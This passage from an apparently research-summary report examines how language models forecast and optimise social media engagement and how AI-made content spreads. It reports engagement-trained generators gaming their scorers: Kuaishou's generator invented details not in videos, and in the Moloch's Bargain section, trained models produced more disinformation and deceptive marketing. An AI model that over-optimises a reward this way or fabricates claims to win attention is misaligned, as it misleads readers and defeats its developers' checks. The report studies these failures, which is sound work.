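where a is the appeal of the story, s is the score the model gives the headline, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. All headlines for a story share the same a, so a headline gets no credit for introducing a popular story. Training adjusts the model until the predicted rates fit the recorded views and clicks as closely as possible. When click rates are around 1%, a headline whose s is 0.5 higher than its rival's should get about 1.65 times as many clicks.

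Fine-tuning corrects a tendency to overrate headlines with question marks. These headlines tended to lose, but Qwen without fine-tuning favoured them, and Opus 5.5 penalised them less than half as much as readers did. The fine-tuned models came close to the real effect. Prompted models may be reproducing what people say they like instead of what they click on. Jung and An did not survey readers, so they could not check this.

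### Clicks, watch time and likes

The advantage of fine-tuning depends on what the model has to predict. Jung and An compared Sonnet 5.5 with a fine-tuned 8B model on three other datasets. The models had to predict which of several news articles a reader clicked, which of two short videos a viewer watched for longer, and whether a short video was in the top or bottom quarter by likes per view.

| Task and information given | Guessing | Sonnet 5.5, asked | 8B model, fine-tuned |
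|---|---|---|---|
| News click, titles only | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News click, plus reader's history | 22% | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Watch time, captions only | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time, plus viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Likes, title and category | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| Likes, plus description of frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |

For news, information about the reader improved predictions much more than fine-tuning did. Predictions of watch time stayed close to chance unless the model had information about the viewer, and even then only Sonnet improved noticeably. Fine-tuning helped most with predicting likes, and the fine-tuned model kept a 20-point lead on 200 new videos when the models were also given descriptions of the frames. But a model given only length scored 68.6% on the original videos, so much of the 71.8% score from titles may reflect length rather than an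 ability to predict what people enjoy.

There is a similar gap for tweets. In PersuasionBench, a test that Jung and An describe, models had to pick which of two tweets by the same brand got more likes. GPT-4o was right 60–62% of the time after seeing ten examples, while a smaller model trained on like counts was right 76–81% of the time.

### Popular videos and viral Reddit posts

In *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors*, Kayal, Mettes and colleagues (2025) turned 13,639 YouTube videos into text. One model described ten frames from each minute of video, and another combined these descriptions with the title, captions and uploader's description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether each video was a "global big hit" or a "local hit". Global hits were in the top quarter of the dataset for both views and the number of countries where they trended, and local hits were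 in the bottom quarter for both. Always answering "global" would be right 54% of the time.

A plain prompt scored 62.5%. Showing the model ten similar videos with their outcomes raised the score to 72%, and asking it to suggest why some had been bigger hits raised the score further, to 82%. A conventional neural network scored 80%, and adding its prediction to the prompt gave the best result, 85.5%.

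The 82% result required labelled examples but, as Kayal and colleagues stress, no fine-tuning. Copying the most common outcome among the ten most similar videos scored 79%, so most of the improvement over the plain prompt did not depend on a language model making the forecast.

Reddit results are weaker. *Reddit-V* (El-amrany, Brust and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,587 posts with images and labelled as viral the 12.7% that were in the top 20% for both upvotes and comments. It measured performance with a balanced F1 score, which rewards a model for finding viral posts without raising many false alarms. Eight open models without special training scored between 0.33 and 0.40. CLIP and IDEFICS, two image-and-text models fine-tuned on part of the data, scored 0.475 and 0.436.

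The untrained models may not have been forecasting at all. Two of the eight scored exactly 0.333, which is what a model would get by giving every post the same answer, if the score is an average over two classes of equal size. All eight were small, with at most about 13 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. El-amrany and colleagues present the task as prediction before any engagement, but their prompts included first-hour upvotes and the sentiment of comments, and the models still did badly.

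In *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing what the public is currently interested in helps predict which posts go viral. They labelled 9.7% of 788,873 posts from ten Reddit communities as viral, mainly those in the top tenth of their community. For each day, they listed up to 512 Wikipedia articles whose readership had recently at least doubled from one day to the next. Their model, ViralityNet, learned to give more weight to the trending topics most relevant to a post.

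Their main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which Dogan and colleagues also used for memes. Guessing would score about 0.10. With only the post's text, its community and basic details such as the posting time, the model scored 0.343. Adding the year raised this to 0.355, and adding the Wikipedia trends raised it to 0.358, a gain so small it could be noise. At the setting the researchers chose, the model found 53% of viral posts, and 32% of the posts it flagged were viral. It tended to miss posts that succeeded through a community's own humour, relatability or outrage. Wikipedia readership is a crude measure of these qualities, so better trend data might help more.

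### What can inflate a score

A language model may have seen the test posts, or news about them, during training. The videos in the YouTube study came from 2021 to 2023, before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, so the model may have recognised some of the biggest hits. Upworthy poses the same risk because its archive is public and the site published only the winning headlines. Jung and An gave Qwen3 8B the first half of each of 600 headlines and asked it to complete them. It reproduced one exactly and recalled winners no better than losers. This rules out word-for-word memory as the main explanation for the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but vaguer memories could still help. Jung and An did not run the check on the commercial models.

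Splitting posts at random into training and test data causes a different problem, because the model can learn from March posts how a news story did and then "predict" February posts about the same story. Somvanshi's group split its data this way on purpose and does not claim to forecast later posts. Most of ViralityNet's small improvement came from knowing the year, but a model forecasting next year's posts would have no posts from that year to train on.

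For headlines, the age of the training data seems to matter less. When Jung and An trained the embedding classifier only on experiments from before late June 2013 and tested it on headlines from 2015, its score fell by 3.3 points. Training it on an equally small sample of recent headlines lowered its score by 1.9 points, so most of the loss came from having less data.

A model can also predict engagement well largely from an account's fame, rather than from the quality of its content. *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model that explains about 82% of the variance in brands' engagement, measured on a logarithmic scale. Features based on the brand's own posting history account for 51% of the total feature importance, and features of the text for only 13%. Titles can also reveal that a video involves someone famous. One video in the YouTube study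 has Cristiano Ronaldo's name in its title, which helps a forecaster a lot in predicting its likely audience but is no evidence of how well the video was made.

A study's choice of examples can make virality easy to forecast. Every video in the YouTube study had already reached a trending list, and the researchers removed everything between the two extreme groups. Even a forecaster that separates these groups well may be of little use on ordinary uploads. Suppose it correctly classifies 85% of both hits and non-hits. Among 10,000 posts, 100 of them hits, it would flag 85 hits and 1,485 other posts, so only about 5% of flagged posts would be hits.

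The Upworthy scores also depend on which headlines are compared. When the pairs were split into thirds by difference in click rate, the 0.6B model was right on 87% of the pairs with the largest differences and 80% of those with the smallest. When the best 8B model picked the winner from all the headlines in an experiment, including close contests, it was right 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

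### Simulated audiences

Marketers and researchers would like to replace test readers with simulated ones. In the simplest version, a model receives short descriptions of several people, called personas, and rates a post as each of them. More elaborate versions simulate a whole platform. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), agents browse a feed of real tweets and choose whether to like, comment, repost or follow. The agents' ages, genders and education levels come from population data.

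These audiences can match people well on some tasks. An earlier project by Park and colleagues gave a model two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The resulting agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did when asked again two weeks later. But interviews of that length are expensive, and matching survey answers doesn't show that the agents can predict clicks or shares.

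In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) showed 56 social media posts to 1,511 people in Serbia and had 27 language models predict each person's reactions from a description of that person. The models were right 70.7% of the time overall, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because if 70% of people like a post, predicting "like" for everyone is also right 70% of the time.

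The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which agents had to choose between "like" and "dislike", and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 0 for any forecaster that ignores the post and the person, and 1 for a perfect one. The agents scored 0.29 and a simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.36, so the role-playing gave no advantage over ordinary text analysis.

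Personas can even make forecasts worse. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compares Upworthy headline ratings from a panel of ten personas with ratings from the same model answering as a generic reader, using 30 ratings per headline for each method. Across 188 experiments with a clear winner, the panel picked the winner 39% of the time and the generic reader 55% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 42% and 62%. The panel did better in a less controlled comparison on Reddit, so personas may help in some settings.

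Models also seem to predict clicks less accurately when asked for a personal reaction. Haiku 5.5 scored 61% when Jung and An asked it which headline got more clicks, but 51% when they asked which it would click as a reader. Sonnet 5.5 fell from 68% to 65.5%.

### Too little variety and too little influence

Simulated people resemble one another too much. In the case studies in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than humans' did, although the sizes of the main effects closely tracked those in human experiments. The paper recommends using agents to study typical behaviour, but not differences between people or rare outcomes. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) lists related problems from earlier research, including effects of the wrong size, missing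 differences between groups, and personas that drift from their assigned character during a conversation.

This is a serious weakness for forecasting virality, because sharing is rare. If the typical reader would scroll past a post, 1,000 nearly identical agents may all scroll past it, while ten out of 1,000 real people share it. Small errors in the sharing rate can also cause large errors in the forecast. Suppose each share exposes 90 new people and 1% of them share in turn. R is then 0.9 and the expected cascade size is 10. If the simulated audience shares at a rate of 1.1%, R is 0.99 and the forecast cascade size is 100.

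More detailed personas don't necessarily restore the missing variety. Research reviewed by Bojić and colleagues found that persona details explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most tasks. Models were also less accurate when a persona held an unexpected view, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending, and often gave the stereotypical view instead. A simulated audience with this bias will miss posts that appeal to an unexpected mix of people.

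A panel whose members react separately leaves out the social influence that made Music Lab's charts diverge. Simulated platforms let agents see each other's posts and reactions, but the agents may not respond as people would. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared agents with matched human participants who read messages from their peers and then revised their opinions. Some models, though not all, differed significantly from the humans. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes simulated discussions that often drift towards consensus, while real platforms are known for conflict.

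Researchers therefore need to check a simulation against a known human result. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Jung and An use 417 Upworthy tests to measure how phrasing a headline as a question affects clicks. They report that the uncorrected language-model results recovered only 39% of the human effect. Data from real readers can correct such errors, but then the simulation no longer replaces those readers entirely.

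Even a perfect simulated audience could only estimate the odds that a post would spread widely, because each run would produce different hits, as happened across the groups in Music Lab. A simulation could estimate those odds only if its agents varied and influenced each other about as much as real people do.

### Has the ceiling risen?

Language models have improved forecasts, made before posting, of which headline will get more clicks. On the same Upworthy pairs, a fine-tuned language model was 87% accurate, compared with about 75% for a simple classifier. Headline wording evidently contains more information about clicks than older methods could extract, which supports the suspicion that the earlier Twitter study underestimated how much content matters.

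But this doesn't show that anyone can now predict virality much better. Upworthy's tests removed most of what makes spread hard to predict by holding the story and timing constant, averaging over thousands of readers, and recording clicks instead of shares. None of these studies shows a forecast made before posting that explains more of the variation in cascade size than the 48% Martin and colleagues reached, and the Reddit scores remain low. Language models also have no clear advantage once a post starts to spread. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) found that a specialised model of the sharing network consistently beat three smaller language models, even after fine-tuning.

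The clearer change is that forecasting has become cheaper and easier. Someone with no data on past clicks can now use a commercial model to predict about as accurately as a classifier trained on nearly 5,000 headline pairs. Someone with such data can do much better with modest equipment. Jung and An trained their 8B models on a single Apple computer with 64 GB of memory, and paid $1.16 to have Haiku 5.5 describe the frames of 4,070 videos.

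A language model's forecasts are most useful when there is little time or traffic for testing. When Ye and colleagues replayed Upworthy's experiments with few readers available, following the fine-tuned model's picks produced 8–9% more clicks than a standard test that first divided readers equally among the headlines. With more readers, experiments outperformed the model, and the best results came from starting with its forecasts and correcting them as clicks came in.

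## How AI systems optimise content to spread

Even a rough forecast of how well a post will do is useful to someone who can write many versions and publish only the most promising. AI systems do this in a loop. One model, the generator, writes several versions, and another, the scorer, predicts how well each will do. The system keeps the best, then uses the reactions of real or simulated readers to help retrain the generator, the scorer or both.

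The Chinese video app Kuaishou uses most of this loop to write push notifications, the phone alerts that invite people back to an app. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. One model writes a description of a video. Another, with 8 billion parameters, uses the description to draft notifications in several set styles, such as suspense or practical advice, and a small scorer picks one. To train the scorer, Kuaishou sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users and recorded which got more clicks. As in Upworthy's headline tests, this kept the popularity of the video or its creator from distorting the comparison.

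Retraining goes further than selection because it changes what the generator writes. In the simplest method, developers fine-tune the generator on the winning versions. Preference training uses pairs of winning and losing versions to make text like the winner more likely. In reinforcement learning, the generator keeps writing new text, the scorer grades it, and each round makes high-scoring text more likely.

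Platforms have many user reactions to learn from. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated audience trained on a sample of 636 million reactions, including shares, by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. Outsiders have much less data, because each post goes out once and gets one result. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) built a prototype that addresses this problem on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. It collects different users' posts about the same article and subtracts each user's usual engagement from their post's engagement, so that large accounts don't dominate. It then gives a text generator more reward the more closely its text resembles a post that did well. This resemblance doesn't guarantee that a new post will succeed, and Krishnan and Evans left a full evaluation for later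 work.

### Why weak forecasts still pay

Suppose that scores and the logarithm of reach both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of r between them. (This r is unrelated to the reproduction number R.) Choosing the highest-scoring of n versions then raises the expected log reach by

gain = r × m(n)

standard deviations, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and each standard deviation of score is worth r standard deviations of log reach.

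A scorer that explains 10% of the variance in log reach has a correlation of about 0.32 with it. The highest-scoring of 100 versions is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean score, so posting that version raises expected log reach by 0.32 × 2.51, or about 0.8 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten in reach, the reach of a typical post rises by a factor of 10^0.8, or about six.

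| Versions to choose from | Scorer explains 1% of variance | Scorer explains 10% | Scorer explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 times the reach | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 1.4 times | 3.1 times | 12 times |
| 100 | 1.8 times | 6.2 times | 59 times |
| 1,000 | 2.1 times | 11 times | 196 times |

A scorer that explains 10% of the variance would look almost useless in a direct test. Under the same assumptions, the chance that it correctly picks the better of two posts is

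accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which is only 60% when r is 0.32. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also assumes normal errors to connect a scorer's accuracy on pairs with the real gain from choosing the best of many. The gain is large because the system applies a slight advantage to the most extreme of 100 candidates.

The sixfold figure is best read as a high-end example. A standard deviation of a factor of ten is plausible for posts across a whole platform, but 100 versions of one message from one account have the same topic, audience and timing, so their reach varies much less. If one standard deviation were a factor of two, the same selection would raise reach by about 70%.

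The correlation is likely to be lower as well. Martin and colleagues explained 48% of the variance in retweets, but mostly from the account's past success, which is the same for every version it could post. A scorer can therefore forecast well across a platform but be no help in choosing between versions of a post. The formula also assumes that scores are as reliable for the highest-rated versions as for the rest, and they often aren't.

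### Gains in clicks

In 2024 Meta ran a field test of a tool that suggests new wordings for advertisers' text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a scorer on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that differed only in their text. They then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, to write text that the scorer rated highly. The ten-week test randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate a curated set of ads.

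Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13% for the relative increase, so the true effect could be quite small. The scorer picked the better of two ads only about 57% of the time. By the formula above, this corresponds to an r of about 0.22, which explains about 5% of the variance, so a weak forecast was enough for a commercially useful gain.

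The gain also depended on advertisers, who decided which suggestions to use. Those with AdLlama created more variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8). Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may come from giving it more to choose from. Jiang and colleagues found no evidence that AdLlama changed the number of views, which suggests that the ads got more response from a similar number of views.

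Kuaishou's scorer was better, picking the winner in 74% of pairs. In a live test, clicks per notification rose by 14% where the new system replaced older AI-written text. Across the wider pool, which included human-written notifications, they rose by 4%, and the number of daily users rose by 0.07%. The older text came from a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, so a much smaller generator with a good scorer beat a very large model without one. The gain came from fine-tuning the generator as well as from selecting among its drafts. Before fine-tuning, the scorer rated the best new draft above the old notification 44% of the time, compared with 83% afterwards.

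In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a model write several titles for each of a million products on Alibaba's shopping platform and tested them for two weeks against the existing human-written titles. The more titles the model wrote for a product, the more often at least one of them beat the human title. But the titles also became more repetitive, and a smaller share of them won. Near-duplicates add little to the n in the best-of-n formula. Some of the wins were probably luck, because having more titles makes it more likely that one will get a high click rate by chance.

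Chen and colleagues then trained the model on 50,000 of these wins, but its titles beat the human ones only 42.1% of the time. They blame noisy feedback, since few products had enough views for a reliable comparison. Models trained on products with at most 100 views picked the winner in 52.3% of test pairs, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500 views. They improved the results by having the model imitate the styles of titles that had done well. They also gave larger wins more weight in training and halved the weight of any win that did not recur in an identical parallel test. The final system's titles got 1.11% more clicks per view than human-written ones.

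These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Meta and Kuaishou compared their systems with other AI-written text, while Alibaba compared its system with human writing and found by far the smallest gain.

### Overfitting to a scorer

Choosing the highest score also means choosing some of the scorer's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which a score is the true value plus independent random noise. If both are normal, an item whose score is above average has an expected true lead of

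true lead = score lead × V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise. For a scorer that explains 10% of the variance, only a tenth of the apparent lead is real. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The best-of-n formula already allows for it. The disappointment may be large, but a higher score still means a better post on average.

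*Embedded Agency* uses the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases where optimisation produces items so unusual that the relation between score and value no longer holds. For example, a scorer trained on ordinary headlines, where numbers help, may give a very high score to a headline that is nearly all numbers.

How much damage this does depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a simulation that repeatedly picked the highest-scoring item from as many as 65,536 random items. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen item kept rising as the number of items grew. With heavy-tailed errors, selection could stop working because the top scores went to items with very large errors. In the most extreme case, selection never noticeably raised the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that scores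 and true values can become negatively correlated among the top-scoring items. This happens when the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values have. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimisation remains useful when the true values have the heavier tail.

Reach is itself heavy-tailed, which helps anyone selecting posts. But these results concern items drawn at random. Reinforcement learning steers the generator towards content the scorer overrates, so large scoring errors should be more common than in a random sample.

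While Meta was training AdLlama, the scores kept rising, but after a certain point the text became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues used a small number of human ratings and a second scorer, trained on different data, to choose which version to keep. They also penalised length, because the model tended to write ever longer ads. Kuaishou ran into the same problem. Its notifications got more clicks when they mentioned pop idols or specific numbers, and Bie and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could exaggerate this preference until the generator made up details that weren't in the video. They therefore used only fine-tuning and selection.

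When many people write for one ranking system, the features it rewards can gradually become a poorer guide to quality. *CHASE* (2026) simulated creators repeatedly rewriting documents to rank higher with a fixed AI ranker. Across six subject areas, the rewarded features became less predictive of independent judges' assessments of quality.

Engagement gains measured only by a scoring model therefore deserve less weight. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on the most-liked comments wrote comments predicted to get about three times the engagement of a baseline model's (7.25 against 2.20). The fine-tuned model's comments may score well partly because they resemble earlier popular ones.

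### Moloch's Bargain

Optimising for engagement might also make a model less truthful. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote social media posts about news articles, sales pitches for products and campaign statements for election candidates. For the social media task, a model wrote two posts about each of 1,024 articles, and GPT-4o mini chose between them in the role of 20 different people.

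El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to write posts like those that most of the simulated readers preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each reader thought of the two posts. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles.

The best-known result, from Qwen trained with text feedback, is a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% means that simulated readers preferred the trained model's post to the original model's 57.5% of the time, 7.5 percentage points more than an even split. It doesn't measure likes or shares. The share of posts with disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, but more than 95% of posts still contained none.

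GPT-4o labelled the disinformation, and it agreed with people on 18 of the 20 examples they also checked. A check this small can't rule out an error rate of a few per cent, which is about as high as the rates being compared.

The result also varied between models and audiences. After text feedback, Llama's posts won 52.4% of comparisons, and their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies. Disinformation rose again for Qwen with text feedback, this time by 77%, but fell for the other three combinations of model and method.

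The evidence of harm is more consistent in the sales and election tasks. Misleading product claims and populist language increased with both models, both methods and both audiences. However, the abstract pairs gains and harms from different training runs. It lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the run with the 6.3% gain.

The simulated readers saw the posts without the articles, so they had no direct way to notice when a post got the facts wrong. In one example, the original article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80. Real readers sometimes know the facts or look them up, and El and Zou acknowledge that this could reduce the incentive to fabricate. But many real readers also see only the post.

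El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the advantage found in the simulation. This suggests that some of what a model learns from a simulated audience carries over to real customers. The test doesn't show that the social media gain would carry over, or that disinformation helped to produce that gain.

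In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), human participants gave charity appeals written by language models higher engagement ratings than appeals written by people, by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. However, how people respond in a study may differ from what they share with friends.

### From clicks to onward sharing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence*, come closer to measuring spread. They used data on 13,863 users and 6,112 posts from Weibo to train a model to estimate how likely one user is to repost a given text by another. Three small language models then rewrote posts to make them more popular, and the researchers simulated how far the originals and rewrites would spread between followers.

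The original posts reached 122 users on average. Simply asking a model to make a post more engaging raised this by 11%, averaged over the three models. Adding a few examples of popular and unpopular posts to the request raised it by 17%.

Tailoring a post to its audience did not help further. The gain over the original was 16.3% when the models were also given posts that people in the author's network had shared, and 17.5% when they were given posts drawn at random from the whole dataset. The examples may have helped mainly by showing the models what Weibo posts look like.

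Zhao and colleagues did not publish any of the rewritten posts. Their estimator was trained on posts by people and may be inaccurate for AI rewrites. Their simulation also leaves out recommendations.

| Study | Compared with | What it measured | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | AI model trained by imitation | Real clicks per view | 6.7% |
| Bie and colleagues | Earlier AI-written text | Real clicks per notification | 14.1% |
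| Chen and colleagues | Human-written titles | Real clicks per view | 1.1% |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Human-written appeals | Participants' engagement ratings | 0.2 standard deviations |
| El and Zou (Qwen, text feedback) | Same model before training | Choices by simulated readers | 57.5% of comparisons won |
| Zhao and colleagues | Original posts | Simulated reposts | 11–17% |

None of these studies posted optimised content on a social network and measured how often real people shared it. The clicks they recorded were real, but the only reposts were simulated.

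The branching formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a gain in sharing would increase a post's expected size. Suppose optimisation made each viewer 7% more likely to share a post, similar to AdLlama's gain in clicks. For a post with an R of 0.23, which matches the average Twitter cascade, the expected size would rise only from 1.30 to 1.33. For a post with an R of 0.9, it would rise from 10 to 27. However, a gain in clicks may not bring an equal gain in shares.

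### What X's ranking system rewards

A post also has to get past the platform's own scorer. X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, analyse the step that decides the order of posts in a user's feed. For each post, X predicts the probability that the user will react in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

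score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + other terms.

Because the score is a sum, one kind of reaction can make up for another. For example, a 1% chance of a reply, a 30% chance of a repost and a 40% chance of a like together contribute 0.635 to a post's score. Chances of 4%, 5% and 10% contribute 0.640. The two posts rank almost equally, even though the first draws mostly instant reactions and the second draws more conversation.

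Li and Gao classify likes and reposts as fast reactions, since they take one click, and replies and quote posts as slow ones, since they require writing. They argue that fast reactions give unreliable sources an advantage. Among 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, they compared posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sites that had received the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes on the low-credibility posts, compared with 46% on the high-credibility posts.

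To see how much the scoring rule matters, Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking system, trained it on the election data and simulated different rules. The most effective rule counted a post's likes and reposts in full only if its predicted replies and quotes reached a threshold. This reduced low-credibility posts' share of total exposure by 3% to 8%, depending on the threshold, with no loss of engagement in the simulation. Changing the weights worked much less well. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74% widened the gap in exposure in favour of low-credibility posts. X cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0 in 2026, but this change made no significant difference in the simulation.

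The study's title overstates its findings. The low-credibility posts averaged about a third as many views as the high-credibility ones. Li and Gao claim only that low-credibility posts get more exposure under X's formula than they would under a rule that required replies. The credibility labels also describe websites, not individual claims. Posts that a language model or X's users had rated as misleading did not depend more on fast reactions than other posts did, and the threshold would have demoted them slightly less. The reconstruction also uses far less data than X's real system.

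Under the additive formula, a generator can gain reach by provoking quick reactions, even if hardly anyone replies. Replies needn't be thoughtful to count either, since an insult counts as much as an argument. Li and Gao expect their threshold to be harder to manipulate because writing replies takes more effort than clicking. AI weakens this argument because a language model can write thousands of replies with little human effort.

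## How far AI-made content spreads in practice

Evidence on how AI-made content spreads among real people on real platforms comes from posts that users have identified as AI-made, a few videos that reached mass audiences, and covert campaigns that AI companies have caught using their models. These sources address a question that advert clicks and reposts in simulations leave open, but none of them is a random sample. Somebody had to notice each post or campaign first, and whether they did depends partly on how far it had spread.

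### Misleading posts on X

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, compared AI-made misinformation on X with other misinformation on the platform. They used 82,076 posts that X's users had corrected through Community Notes between January 2023 and January 2025. Community Notes lets users write a correction to a post, which X shows to everyone once users with differing views have rated it helpful. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts from the corrections alone, labelling a post AI-made if a user had said so in a correction. This gave 6,024 AI-made posts, most of them with images or videos, and 76,052 other misleading posts for comparison.

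| | AI-made posts, simple average | AI-made posts, after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 40% more | 12% more |
| Reposts | 17% more | 16% more |
| Likes | 48% more | 19% more |

The controls include the post's topic and tone, whether it had a picture or video, the month, and the account's age and follower count. Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that AI-made misinformation is more likely to go viral, but they measured average counts, not the chance of passing any threshold. People who saw the AI-made posts were also not much more likely to repost them. Dividing reposts by views gives about 3% more reposts per view after controls, and 17% fewer in the raw averages.

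Other features of a post mattered more. In the same analysis, posts with a video got 46% more reposts than posts with only text, and posts with an image got 30% more. Some of AI's practical advantage may come from letting people who can't film or draw publish pictures and videos. About 87% of the AI-made posts had an image or video, compared with 70% of the others. Controlling for format removes this part of the advantage from the estimate.

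A bigger problem is that the sample is mostly posts that had already spread widely. Together they had more than 168 billion views and 115 million reposts, an average of about 2 million views and 1,400 reposts each. Very few posts on Twitter ever got 1,400 reposts. The study can therefore compare popular AI-made posts with other popular posts, but it can't show how often AI-made posts fail to spread.

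The selection alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose AI-made and other posts spread equally well, but users correct a silly AI picture only after it has spread 16% further than an ordinary false claim would need to. If half of the posts that reach any given size go on to double, as in the power law that fitted Facebook's cascades, the median corrected post is twice the size at which users start correcting. The median AI-made post in the sample would then be 16% larger than the median of the others. This is plausible because the language model rated 77% of the AI-made posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others.

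The bias could also make AI-made content seem less viral than it is. If nobody recognises a convincing fake as AI-made, it ends up in the comparison group or gets no correction, and such fakes may spread the most. Drolsbach and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causes and suggest controlled experiments. A good experiment would randomly assign AI-made and human-made versions of the same message to similar accounts and count every post, including those that don't spread.

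OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes social media posts that a Russia-linked network generated in one batch with ChatGPT. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI thinks the main reason was probably the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This fits the finding on Twitter that an account's past success predicts retweets better than the features of a post do. But the posts were not randomly assigned to accounts, and the operators may have given their best material to their largest accounts.

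Posts from the same account, in the same format, can differ widely in reach. OpenAI tracked a covert operation whose TikTok channel published 56 videos with an AI newsreader. The most popular had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87. The operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four retweets.

### The Lego-style war videos

The clearest case in 2026 of AI-made political content reaching a mass audience came from the war that began in February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Explosive Media, an outlet in Tehran, had been posting one-minute Farsi videos with human presenters since June 2025, but few people watched them. On 7 March 2026 it switched to AI animations in English, with Lego-like figures, rap lyrics and jokes about President Trump.

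*Explosive Media*, an analysis by RRM Canada, a government unit that tracks foreign information operations, estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide saw the animations in March. The unit thinks the true figure is probably about 200 million, because platforms often removed the videos along with their view counts. The analysis also gives 83 million as the total number of views, so fewer people may have seen the animations. For comparison, 83 million is about twice the US audience of the most widely seen Facebook post of the following quarter.

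News reports agree on the rough scale. In April, Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026) reported more than a dozen videos since the start of the war, many with millions of views. The BBC reported an estimate that AI-generated propaganda clips had drawn hundreds of millions of views during the war. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that RRM Canada cites, put Iran's AI-driven operations, which included videos in the style of Minecraft and Pixar, at over a billion views in the first month. These totals cover different videos and periods and can't all be exact, but even the lowest is far above anything in the covert campaigns that AI companies describe.

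State media helped the small outlet reach people at the start. Accounts belonging to Russia's RT and an Iranian state broadcaster promoted the first animation on X within 12 hours. But accounts located in Iran or Russia brought in only about 4 million of the 83 million views, and RRM Canada concludes that state media did little to keep the videos spreading. Location is a rough guide to state media's role, because a state broadcaster can post from abroad. The BBC also found that Iranian and Russian state media accounts regularly shared the videos with millions of followers. The videos got more views on TikTok than on any other platform. Western news outlets added to the audience by covering the videos, and the British channel GB News posted one on its TikTok account.

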